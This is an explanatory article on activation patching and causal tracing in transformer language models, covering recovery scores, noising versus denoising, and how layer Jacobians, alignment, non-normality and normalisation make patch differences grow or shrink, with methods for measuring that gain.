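# Stability of activation patching and causal tracing when layers amplify changes

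## What activation patching and causal tracing measure

Activation patching is a method for studying how a neural network produces its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves an activation, one of the intermediate vectors the network computes. The researcher then runs the network on another input, replaces the same activation with the saved value, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and records how the output changes. Causal tracing repeats this across many layers and words to map where a behaviour arises. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to identify the algorithms trained networks use.

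When a researcher overwrites an activation, the change passes through every later layer before it affects the output, and those layers may amplify it, shrink it or change its direction. How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from the experiment.

### One patch, step by step

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each token is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. If $h_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what the next layer computes from it, then

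$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

The added part comes from attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

A standard example comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and its answer is "Rome". The two need the same number of tokens, so that every place in one run has a counterpart in the other. The experiment takes three runs:

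1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations. This is the source run.
2. Run the corrupted prompt untouched and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one chosen site with the saved value. This is the receiving run. The site might be one layer's residual stream at one token, or the output of a single attention head.

The patch difference is the saved activation minus the one it replaces. If the third run gives "Paris" and the second did not, the saved activation at that site was enough, in this setting, to restore the clean answer.

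The choice of prompts determines which components activation patching can identify. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this by pairing a sentence about the Colosseum with different prompts. Using a prompt about the Louvre changes little besides the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian changes the language but keeps the fact. Swapping "in the city of" and "in the country of" identifies the components that determine which attribute the model recalls. None of these comparisons detects components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that register that the answer should be a place.

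The researcher also needs a readout, a single number that summarises the output. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Probabilities are easier to grasp but distort small effects, because the readout itself then amplifies some changes more than others, independently of the layers. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

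To compare sites, researchers usually rescale the readout into a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. The score is then (3 + 3) / (5 + 3), or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the patch did not change the corrupted result, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Some papers multiply the score by 100, including *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which uses probabilities instead of logits.

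An intermediate score does not always mean that the patch restored part of the clean answer. If a patch destroyed the model's preference between the two cities, the logit difference would go to 0 and the score to 3/8, or 0.375, although nothing about Paris had been restored. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the logit of each answer separately. Scores below 0 mean that the patch pushed the output further from the clean answer. Scores above 1 are also possible, because nothing in the formula caps the score. Some attention heads consistently work against the right answer, so an experiment that restores the helpful components and leaves those heads out can recover more than the original performance. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) holds that scores above 1 cannot legitimately occur, and treats them in one model, StableLM-2, as the sign of an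 invalid patch. That may well be right for StableLM-2, but it is too strict as a general rule.

### Noising, denoising and corruption by random noise

The example above uses denoising, which inserts clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, inserting corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give opposite results for the same activation. For example, if a component C produces the answer only when A and B both supply the right input, denoising A alone does not restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two inputs, denoising either one restores the answer, and noising either one alone leaves it intact.

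The two patching directions also differ because of depth. A clean activation from layer 20 is already the result of 20 clean layers of computation. Denoising, which patches this activation into a corrupted run, can therefore restore the answer even though every earlier component in that run stays corrupted, including components that the behaviour needs.

There are also two common ways to produce the corrupted run. One is to write a second real prompt, as with the Colosseum. The other is to keep the clean prompt and add random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the embeddings. Adding noise requires no matching prompt, but it can put the network into off-distribution states, which are internal states it does not reach on ordinary text. Zhang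 and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a substituted landmark. They suspect that noise breaks some of the model's internal mechanisms, but they do not claim that the noise results are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, the substituted prompts gave the sharper peak.

### Names and origins

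"Activation patching", "interchange intervention", "swap" and "causal tracing" often refer to the same operation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that an "activation patch" is typically an interchange intervention, but that some researchers also use the term for zeroing out an activation or transforming it in other ways. They propose keeping "activation patch" as the broad term. An interchange intervention, or swap, is then a patch that inserts the value the same site took on another real input. Causal tracing applies denoising patches one place at a time across layers and tokens.

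The receiving run also has several names. Heimersheim and Nanda call it the "destination". *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) calls it the "target", and both runs there start from the same prompt and differ only in what the model then generated. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) calls it the "recipient" and the other run the "donor".

The methods grew out of two papers from 2020. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a statistical technique that separates a drug's direct effect from the part that runs through an intermediate step, such as the aspirin that patients take for a side effect. They gave a language model the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" gave the total effect. Keeping "nurse" but patching one neuron or attention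 head, which means setting it to its value under "man", gave the indirect effect through that component. In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) defined the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built it into a test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to locate the recall of facts. By 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda thought that its noise-based form had fallen out of use, but the 2026 work on diffusion language models follows the original procedure and uses the same size of noise.

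### Jacobians and gain

To say whether a layer stretches a change, one needs a description of how its output responds when its input moves slightly. The Jacobian supplies it. It is a matrix of partial derivatives, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the $i$-th output number moves as the $j$-th input number moves. Take a residual stream of only two numbers, and a layer whose Jacobian at the current activation is

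$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A small difference of (0.1, 0) between two runs comes out of this layer as (0.12, 0). The gain is the difference's length after the layer divided by its length before, which here is 1.2. A difference of (0, 0.1) comes out as (0, 0.05), a gain of 0.5. A difference of (0.1, 0.1) comes out as (0.12, 0.05). Its length falls from about 0.141 to 0.13, a gain of about 0.92. A layer's gain therefore depends on the direction of the difference.

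The singular values of a matrix are its gains along a special set of perpendicular directions, here 1.2 and 0.5. The largest, called the top singular value, is the greatest gain that any small difference can have. *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes it for the parts of a transformer layer, along with the average stretching of a randomly oriented difference. The top singular value can exceed 1 even when the layer shrinks a typical difference. This happens in the small matrix above, where the root-mean-square gain over all directions is 0.92. A real Jacobian has thousands of rows and columns and changes with the activation where it is computed. It also describes only small differences, and the difference in a full swap is often not small.

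Cumulative gain measures how much a change grows or shrinks across several layers, from the patched site to a later layer or to the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) uses the Jacobian from one layer's residual stream to the logits. It starts from the view that changes in most directions leave the output unchanged, while changes in a small subset shift it measurably. A difference can therefore grow inside the network and still have little effect on the output.

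### If every layer stretched the difference

If each of 30 layers multiplied the length of a difference by 1.2, the difference would end up $1.2^{30}$, or about 237, times as long as it began. An experiment seems fragile when a small disturbance grows that much.

The figure assumes that each layer stretches exactly the direction that the previous layer produced, but trained networks seem to do this only partly. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training Pythia, a family of open language models, makes each layer stretch differences more but leaves the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned. Some growth still occurs. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on problems reworded without changing their meaning, and tracked how far the rewording moved the models' internal predictions. In the model Mistral, rewordings that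 flipped the answer had moved the predictions about 1.7 times as far as those that didn't by layer 4, and 9.9 times as far by the final layer.

Whether amplification by later layers makes a patch unreliable depends on what a researcher concludes from the patch. The conclusion may be that the change altered this particular output, that one site matters more than another, that the network holds or computes some information at the site, or that the effect carries over to other prompts.

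Comparing a run with and without a change measures that change's effect on the output in that run, and amplification does not make the measurement wrong. Any amplification is part of the effect and may explain why it is large. The computation is also repeatable. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which patches models that go on to use a word they were told to avoid, confirms that a run with nothing patched reproduces the original probability exactly. The remaining risk to this measurement is a bug in the code, as with StableLM-2.

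Ranking sites is harder because a difference's growth depends on where it is inserted. With a gain of 1.2 per layer, a difference inserted after layer 5 passes through 25 more layers and grows about 95-fold, while one inserted after layer 25 passes through 5 and grows about 2.5-fold. Two differences of equal length would then arrive with lengths 38 times apart only because they started at different layers. Real swaps are harder still to compare, since the difference available at layer 25 has usually already grown in earlier layers. The layers where patches work best can also differ from those where signs of failure appear. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), clean patches worked best in layers 1 to 8 of the model Phi-3.5, while the signal of the coming failure took shape only in late layers. The two findings are compatible if an early repair leaves most of the network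 free to compute the right answer and the late signal accumulates across layers.

A large effect is not enough to show what information a site holds, because the site may carry only a small trigger that later layers turn into the answer. Strong amplification makes this easier. An example from Geiger, Lu and colleagues shows what better evidence looks like. A network sums three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one site holds the sum of the first two. If the network runs on (1, 2, 3) with that site's activation replaced by its activation from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other number counts against the hypothesis, however far the output moved, and the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs. Meng and colleagues treated the storage of facts in middle layers as a hypothesis and tested it by editing the weights there. The size of the patched site also limits what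 can be claimed. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* notes that patching a layer's entire attention output cannot single out one head.

Amplification causes the most difficulty when generalizing an effect to other prompts, because the Jacobian changes with the activation. The same difference may grow on one prompt and shrink on the next. Heimersheim and Nanda limit any patching result to the distribution of prompts used to obtain it, and the early evidence supports this. Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran about 7 million swaps at one site in the language model BERT, one for every pair of examples in their dataset. They found that the network matched their algorithm on several subsets, the largest containing 98 examples, but they did not search exhaustively, so larger subsets may exist. Results can also differ between models. In *Fragile Reasoning*, patching repaired 71.7 percent of the failures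 in Llama-3, 5 percent in Mistral and none in Qwen.

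## How to calculate whether a patch grows or shrinks

An exact formula relates the difference at the end of the network to the difference at the patched site, using the Jacobians of the layers in between. It holds for patches of any size and also gives an upper limit on their growth.

### The exact formula

Suppose a researcher patches the residual stream after layer $l$. Let $h_l$ be the state of the receiving run there before the patch, and $\delta_l$ the patch difference, so that the patched state is $h_l + \delta_l$. The state here means the residual streams of all tokens joined into one long vector, because attention carries a change at one token to later tokens. Write $F_l(h) = h + f_l(h)$ for everything the next layer does, including copying its input forward. After that layer, the two runs differ by

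$$\delta_{l+1} = F_l(h_l + \delta_l) - F_l(h_l).$$

To bring in the Jacobian $J_l$ of $F_l$, move from the unpatched state to the patched one along a straight line, in tiny steps. The Jacobian at each point gives the effect of the next tiny step. Adding up the steps gives

$$\delta_{l+1} = \bar J_l\,\delta_l, \qquad \bar J_l = \int_0^1 J_l(h_l + t\,\delta_l)\,dt.$$

The matrix $\bar J_l$ is the layer's Jacobian averaged along the segment between the unpatched and patched states. The following layer receives $\delta_{l+1}$, and the same argument applies to it, with a new segment between the states that the two runs have reached by then. After the last of $L$ layers the difference is

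$$\delta_L = \bar J_{L-1}\,\bar J_{L-2} \cdots \bar J_{l+1}\,\bar J_l\;\delta_l.$$

The step from the final state to the logits is one more function, with its own averaged Jacobian.

A layer whose state is a single number shows why the average matters. Let $F(h) = h^2$, with an unpatched state of 1 and a patched state of 3. The difference of 2 becomes $9 - 1 = 8$, a gain of 4. The derivative $2h$ is 2 at the unpatched state and 6 at the patched one, and its average along the segment is 4. The derivative at the unpatched state alone would give a gain of 2.

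Computing the averaged Jacobians requires the states of both runs at every layer, and subtracting those states already gives $\delta_L$. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining growth than for computing it, since it splits the total into contributions from each layer. To predict growth before patching, a researcher can replace each average with the Jacobian at the unpatched state. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tested this shortcut on 46 Jacobians from trained transformer layers by pushing the input along a chosen vector. The error was about 5 percent for pushes of up to a tenth of that vector's length, but a full swap can be much larger than those pushes.

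### The product bound

A matrix lengthens a vector by at most its top singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$. Applying this to each averaged Jacobian in turn gives

$$\|\delta_L\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(\bar J_{L-1}) \cdots \sigma_{\max}(\bar J_l)\;\|\delta_l\|.$$

The top singular value of an average is at most the largest top singular value along the segment, so the bound still holds if we replace each average's top singular value with that maximum.

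*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the general rule behind this product. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between any two inputs. When one function follows another, the constant of the pair is at most the product of the two constants. For a plain network of weight matrices and simple nonlinearities, we can therefore compute an upper bound from the weights alone by multiplying the top singular values of all the matrices by the constants of all the nonlinearities.

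*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute, but warns that it can be too conservative. Part of the excess comes from the nonlinearities. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, has a constant of 1. GELU, a smoother function common in transformers, has a constant of about 1.13, according to Luo and colleagues. Thirty GELU layers would multiply the bound by about 39, although GELU is that steep only for a narrow range of inputs.

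Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity can rise with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. A bound does exist for inputs of limited size. Luo and colleagues review one that grows roughly as $r^2\sqrt{n}$ for large inputs, where $r$ is the maximum input size and $n$ is the number of tokens. A useful bound for a transformer therefore has to be limited to particular prompts or a particular range of states.

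An upper bound below 1 proves that every difference shrinks, but if the bound is above 1, a difference may still grow, shrink or keep its length. The product of the smallest singular values similarly gives a lower bound, but in deep networks the two bounds can be many orders of magnitude apart.

### Alignment between layers

Consider layers that multiply one number in a two-number state by 3 and the other by 0.3. Let $A = \mathrm{diag}(3, 0.3)$ stretch the first number and $B = \mathrm{diag}(0.3, 3)$ stretch the second. Each has a top singular value of 3, so the bound for two layers is 9. If $B$ follows $A$, the product is

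$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

and every difference ends at 0.9 of its original length. The difference (1, 0) grows to (3, 0) in between and then shrinks to (0.9, 0), so someone who measured it only after the first layer would find threefold growth that never reaches the output.

If a second copy of $A$ replaces $B$, the product becomes $\mathrm{diag}(9, 0.09)$. The difference (1, 0) grows ninefold, which is exactly the bound, and (0, 1) shrinks to 0.09 of its length. The layers are just as strong as before, but both now stretch the same direction, which is called alignment.

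When $A$ is applied repeatedly, even a small component in the stretched direction eventually dominates. The difference (0.01, 1) lies almost entirely in the direction that shrinks. Two layers turn it into (0.09, 0.09), and six turn it into about (7.29, 0.001). Its length first shrinks to about an eighth of the original, then grows to about seven times the original.

A real state has thousands of numbers, which widens the gap between the worst case and a typical case. Suppose a stack of layers multiplies one direction out of 4,096 by 9 and all the others by 0.09. The top gain is 9, but the root-mean-square gain over all directions is about 0.17. A patch difference may grow more than a random direction would, because it comes from the network's own activations on two inputs, and training may have made later layers respond strongly to that kind of difference.

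*Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) points out that the product bound is exact only when consecutive Jacobians are aligned. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) estimates that each nonlinearity between layers lowers the true constant by a factor of about $\pi$ relative to this bound, if the leading directions of neighbouring layers are unrelated and each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest. With five linear layers and four nonlinearities between them, the bound would then be nearly 100 times too high, but real layers may not meet either condition.

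Farid measures alignment with a ratio called coherence:

$$\kappa = \frac{\log \sigma_{\max}(J_{L-1}\cdots J_0)}{\sum_l \log \sigma_{\max}(J_l)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the most stretched difference grows over the whole stack, and the denominator measures how much growth the product bound allows. Two copies of $A$ have a coherence of 1. For $A$ followed by $B$, it is about −0.05, which is negative because the pair shrinks everything. In the smaller of the two Pythia models that Farid tested, coherence fell from 0.67 to 0.36 during training.

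In *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, Lowell and Kastner (2024) found the opposite trend in perceptrons, which are plain stacks of weight matrices and nonlinearities. They trained hundreds of six-layer perceptrons on small classification tasks. Their alignment ratio divides the average squared top gain of a product by the product of the average squared top gains. It would be 1 for two copies of $A$ and 0.01 for $A$ followed by $B$. Training raised alignment, so a small change in a narrow set of input directions could cause a large change in the output. These perceptrons had no skip connections, which copy a layer's input to its output, and that may explain the difference from Pythia.

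Neighbouring layers show little alignment in larger language models. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes full Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The 64 leading output directions of each layer overlap with the 64 leading input directions of the next at or near the chance level, about 1.6 percent. Chance overlap is different from the cancellation between $A$ and $B$. In Llama, the product of the Jacobians of all 32 layers concentrates a change at the input into about seven effective directions out of 4,096. Many layers together can therefore favour a few directions even when no two neighbouring layers are well aligned.

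### Non-normality within a layer

Sizes can also mislead within a single matrix. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line. $M$ does not halve every difference, even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5. It turns (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long, because it adds four times the second number to the first. The top singular value of $M$ is 4.06.

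A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The singular values of a normal matrix are the sizes of its eigenvalues, so eigenvalues of 0.5 would mean that the matrix halves the patch. $M$ is non-normal, so its singular values can be much larger or smaller than the sizes of its eigenvalues.

If every layer were $M$, the difference (0, 1) would have lengths of about 4.03, 4.01, 3.00, 2.00, 1.25 and 0.75 after one to six layers. It grows at first but eventually shrinks, as expected from the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues describe the effect of applying one matrix many times, but a network has a fixed number of layers with different weights. Farid therefore uses a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the logarithm of the top singular value of the whole product divided by the number of layers. For $M$ it is 1.40 over one layer and about −0.25 over ten. A positive value means that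 some difference grows over exactly that many layers.

$M$ also shows why the product bound can be loose when every layer is the same. The bound for two copies of $M$ is 16.5, but their product stretches any difference by a factor of at most about 4.02. The first layer turns (0, 1) into (4, 0.5). The second layer halves the 4 to 2 and adds four times 0.5, which gives (4, 0.25), a slightly shorter vector than (4, 0.5).

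Fernando and Guitchounts tested the role of non-normality in trained models using the Schur decomposition, which rewrites a matrix in a form like that of $M$, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the non-normal part above it. They kept the eigenvalues fixed and multiplied the non-normal part by factors between 0 and 2. In $M$, this would mean keeping both entries of 0.5 and changing the 4 to anything between 0 and 8. As they restored the non-normal part, the size of the 32-layer product rose by several orders of magnitude. Removing it from Llama's layers raised the number of effective directions from 7.1 to 45.4. These calculations altered Jacobians, not a running model, but they show that eigenvalues alone would badly underestimate how much trained layers can amplify a difference.

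### Why a top gain above 1 is ordinary

A transformer layer copies its input forward and adds something to it, so its Jacobian has the form

$$J = I + R.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the copy, and $R$ describes how the added part responds to a small difference. For a difference $v$, the squared length after the layer is

$$\|v + Rv\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + 2\,v \cdot Rv + \|Rv\|^2.$$

For the top singular value to be below 1, this would have to be smaller than $\|v\|^2$ for every nonzero $v$. The layer's response would have to oppose the difference in each of thousands of directions, strongly enough to outweigh the last term. The gain is exactly 1 in any direction the layer doesn't respond to, and above 1 in any direction where its response is at a right angle to the difference. We should therefore expect almost any residual layer to have a top singular value above 1, and this is not a sign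 that the network is unstable.

The direction of the response matters far more than the existence of some growth. Suppose that the added response is always 0.2 times as long as the difference that reaches the layer:

| Direction of the response | Gain per layer | Gain over 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the difference | 1.2 | 237 |
| At a right angle to it | 1.02 | 1.8 |
| Opposite to it | 0.8 | 0.001 |

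Luo and colleagues give the general bound for a residual layer as 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the added part. This bound is 1.2 in all three rows, so the product bound is 237 in each.

Multiplying out the layers shows why the bound is so large. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) expands three linear residual layers into eight terms: the untouched input, three terms that pass through one layer, three that pass through two and one that passes through all three. With 30 layers and a response of 0.2, the untouched path and the 30 single-layer paths contribute only 7 to the bound of 237. The rest comes from paths through two or more layers, and the bound assumes that all paths add up in the same direction.

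An experiment on whole layers suggests that such combined terms can be small in practice. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) rearranged a model's weights instead of swapping activations. It compared overwriting one layer with a copy of another to exchanging the positions of two layers. For two linear layers, an exchange changes only the term that passes through both. In every pair tested, exchanging the layers altered the model's predictions no more than overwriting one of them did. Garcia suggests that when two layers nearly commute, meaning that their order hardly matters, an exchange can have little effect even if deep layers have large Jacobians.

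How much of $J$ comes from the copy depends on the layer. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the ratio of the overall size of $R$ to that of $J$ in Llama fell from 0.96 to 0.52 over the depth of the network. Describing a layer as a copy with a small correction is therefore more accurate for late layers than for early ones.

### Normalisation and the growing residual stream

Most current language models normalise the residual stream before each layer computes anything from it. In the simplest version, the layer receives

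$$N(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in one token's vector $h$. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, and both versions usually apply learned scales. The layer then adds its output to the original, unnormalised stream. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, what a layer computes therefore depends far more on the direction of the state than on its length.

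For a small difference $\delta$, normalisation removes the part of $\delta$ that points along the state $h$ and multiplies the rest by $\sqrt{d}/\|h\|$. The response matrix $R$ contains this factor, so doubling the length of $h$ without changing its direction halves $R$ and the response to a given $\delta$.

A researcher should therefore distinguish two kinds of gain. Between layer $l$ and a later layer $m$,

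$$\text{absolute gain} = \frac{\|\delta_m\|}{\|\delta_l\|}, \qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{\|\delta_m\| / \|h_m\|}{\|\delta_l\| / \|h_l\|}.$$

Suppose a patch difference has length 2 in a state of length 40, and later has length 6 in a state of length 240. The absolute gain is 3. The difference has fallen from 5 percent of the state to 2.5 percent, so the relative gain is 0.5. Absolute gain describes the vector after later layers have added to it, while relative gain is closer to what the next normalised layer receives. Relative gain is also usually the better guide to the effect on the logits, because the model normalises the final state before computing them. Farid's per-layer exponent is a relative measure, equal to the logarithm of the top singular value minus the logarithm of the growth in the state's length.

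States do tend to lengthen with depth. If a layer adds an update $u$, the new squared length is

$$\|h + u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot u + \|u\|^2.$$

Even an update at a right angle to the stream makes the stream longer. Thirty such updates of length 5 would take a stream from length 10 to about 29, and thirty updates of the same length along the stream would take it to 160. Figliolia and Millidge point out that only updates that consistently point against the stream could prevent this growth, and that such updates are unlikely to occur by accident in a space with thousands of dimensions. In their experiments, the streams in standard models became up to 120 times as long as those in a design that controls the growth.

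The growth also affects patches that change only the length of a state. Suppose the source run's state points in the same direction as the receiving run's but is twice as long. The next layer computes nearly the same update after the patch, but that update now turns the state less. An update of length 5 at a right angle to a state of length 10 turns it by about 27 degrees, while the same update turns a state of length 20 by about 14 degrees. The patch therefore changes the output by weakening the later layers' influence, even though it doesn't change the direction of the state it replaces.

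An unsuccessful design by Figliolia and Millidge shows how much dividing by the stream's length restrains growth. They multiplied each layer's output by the current length of the stream so that later layers would keep their influence. Because each output had a large component along the stream, each layer in effect multiplied the stream, and the resulting exponential growth made the design highly unstable. Their final version removes the component along the stream before adding the update.

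Other architectures limit the growth differently, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) reviews several of these methods. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$, which makes deeper layers less responsive. Peri-Norm normalises each layer's output as well as its input. Hyper-Connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, so a patch to one stream changes only part of the state. The propagation formula then applies only if the difference $\delta$ includes all the streams.

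### What signal-propagation theory predicts

Signal-propagation theory studies how differences grow with depth in networks whose weights are still random. Averaging over the random weights replaces thousands of individual gains with a few numbers. Much of the theory came from work on training deep networks, because the same Jacobians that carry a difference forward also carry the training signal backward.

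The classic result concerns wide networks without skip connections or normalisation. In work that Farid summarises, Poole and colleagues (2016) found that each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'(\sqrt{Q}\,G)^2\right].$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ sets the variance of the weights, $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity, $Q$ is the typical squared size of the activations once that size has settled, and $G$ is a standard normal random number. For ReLU the average squared slope is 1/2, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. If $\sigma_w^2$ is 2.2, $\chi$ is 1.1, and the length of a small difference grows about 11-fold over 50 layers. If $\sigma_w^2$ is 1.8, it shrinks to about 7 percent of its original value. Researchers call the growing regime chaos and the shrinking regime order. Near the boundary between them, signals travel much further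 through the layers, and very deep networks become trainable.

Skip connections and normalisation replace this exponential behaviour with slower growth. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated the squared gain averaged over all directions and over random draws of the weights. In the simplified theory, attention layers leave this average unchanged, and each MLP layer multiplies it by $1 + c/q$, where $c$ depends on the initial weights and $q$ is the mean squared entry of the state. Because $q$ grows in proportion to depth, the factors approach 1. If each block has one attention layer and one MLP, the factor for block $b$ is about $1 + \zeta/b$ when $b$ is large, and the product of the factors grows as the power law $b^{\zeta}$.

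The exponent $\zeta$ depends on the relative strength of the MLP and attention weights, and is 2/3 for the default initial weights of Alekseev's test model. Between block 12 and block 96, an eightfold increase in depth, the average squared gain would then be $8^{2/3} = 4$, so a typical difference would double in length. The state would become $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as long, so the relative gain would be about 0.7. Because $\zeta$ is at most 1, this theory predicts that the average relative gain does not grow with depth.

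The result changes in some recent transformers that replace LayerNorm with a function similar to tanh, which limits each entry separately instead of dividing by the length of the whole state. Their response to a difference weakens more slowly as the state grows. Alekseev finds that the average squared gain then rises as $e^{\sqrt{b/\lambda}}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the initial weights. This is faster than any power of depth but slower than an exponential. The placement of normalisation also matters, because putting it after the addition, as early transformers did, can make the training signal vanish exponentially on its way back to the early layers.

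Alekseev tested the theory on a 128-block vision transformer with random weights and real images as input. In the middle and deep blocks, the predicted averages were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured ones. The calculation assumes that all token vectors have the same length and are equally similar to one another, and that attention spreads evenly over the tokens. It also assumes that each token can attend to every other, whereas tokens in most language models attend only to earlier ones.

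The larger limitation for patching is that training changes the Jacobians. In OLMo with random weights, Fernando and Guitchounts found that nearly all the layers after the first had almost symmetric Jacobians, with eigenvalues close to 1. A change at the input still had about 326 effective directions at the end of the network. After training, the early and middle layers were much less symmetric, and only about 42 remained. The random-weight theory can therefore indicate how much growth an architecture produces on its own, but not the gain along the particular directions a trained model has learned to use.

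## How to measure amplification in a trained model

Training changes a network's Jacobians, so researchers have to measure a trained model's gains. They can measure the largest gain of any small difference, the average gain of a random difference, or the gain of the difference that a particular patch inserts. These can differ by orders of magnitude in the same model. The gain of the patch difference matters most for patching and takes the least compute to measure.

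### The largest gain of one layer

A layer's largest gain for small differences is the top singular value of its Jacobian, but the full matrix is often too big to compute. For $N$ tokens with $D$ numbers each, the Jacobian has $(ND)^2$ entries. The main model in *Chaos in reason* has 1,536 numbers per token, so the matrix for a 1,000-token text would take up about 9 terabytes in 32-bit precision.

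Power iteration finds the top singular value without building the matrix. It needs two operations that machine-learning software provides. A Jacobian-vector product takes a small difference $v$ at the layer's input and returns $Jv$, the difference it causes at the output. A vector-Jacobian product takes a vector $u$ at the output and returns $J^\top u$, where $J^\top$ is the Jacobian with rows and columns exchanged. The procedure is:

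1. Choose a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $u = Jv$. The length of $u$ is the gain along $v$.
3. Compute $w = J^\top u$.
4. Divide $w$ by its length, use the result as the new $v$, and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's gain, so $v$ turns toward the direction with the largest gain. For the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1.2, 0.5)$ and a starting vector of (0.6, 0.8), step 2 gives a gain of 0.82 in the first round, 1.17 in the second and 1.199 in the third.

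The estimate converges more slowly when the two largest gains are close. If the second is 95 percent of the first, each round reduces its share relative to the first by only about 10 percent. Farid uses 10 rounds and *Chaos in reason* uses 50. Apart from rounding errors, stopping early gives a value that is too low, so a researcher should check that more rounds don't change the result.

Each Jacobian-vector product takes about as much compute as a few runs of the layer. These products can also be used to estimate the average squared gain, which is the mean of $\|Jv\|^2$ over random vectors $v$ of length 1. A few dozen are usually enough.

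### The largest gain over several layers

The same four steps work on any stretch of the network, such as the layers from the patched site to the last layer, if the researcher treats the whole stretch as one function. Each product then passes through all of those layers. The result depends on how well the layers align, so it can be far lower than the figure obtained by multiplying their separate top gains.

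A patch at one token can only insert a difference at that token. Setting the entries of $w$ for all other tokens to zero before step 4 therefore gives the largest gain of any small patch at that site.

Splitting a model into separate functions can introduce errors, for example if a layer loses its position information. Farid therefore checked that running the layers one after another exactly reproduced the original model's states.

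### Recording the patch difference itself

To find out what happened to a particular patch, a researcher can compare two runs:

1. Run the receiving prompt without the patch and save the residual stream after every layer from the patched site on.
2. Run it again with the patch and save the same states.
3. Subtract the two at each layer, and compute the absolute and relative gain.

This method works for patches of any size because it makes no linear approximation. The researcher should save the states of all tokens from the patched one onward, since attention spreads the difference to later tokens, and examine the final token separately, since the model computes its next-token prediction from that state. The result applies only to the patch and prompt tested.

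| Procedure | Approximate cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|
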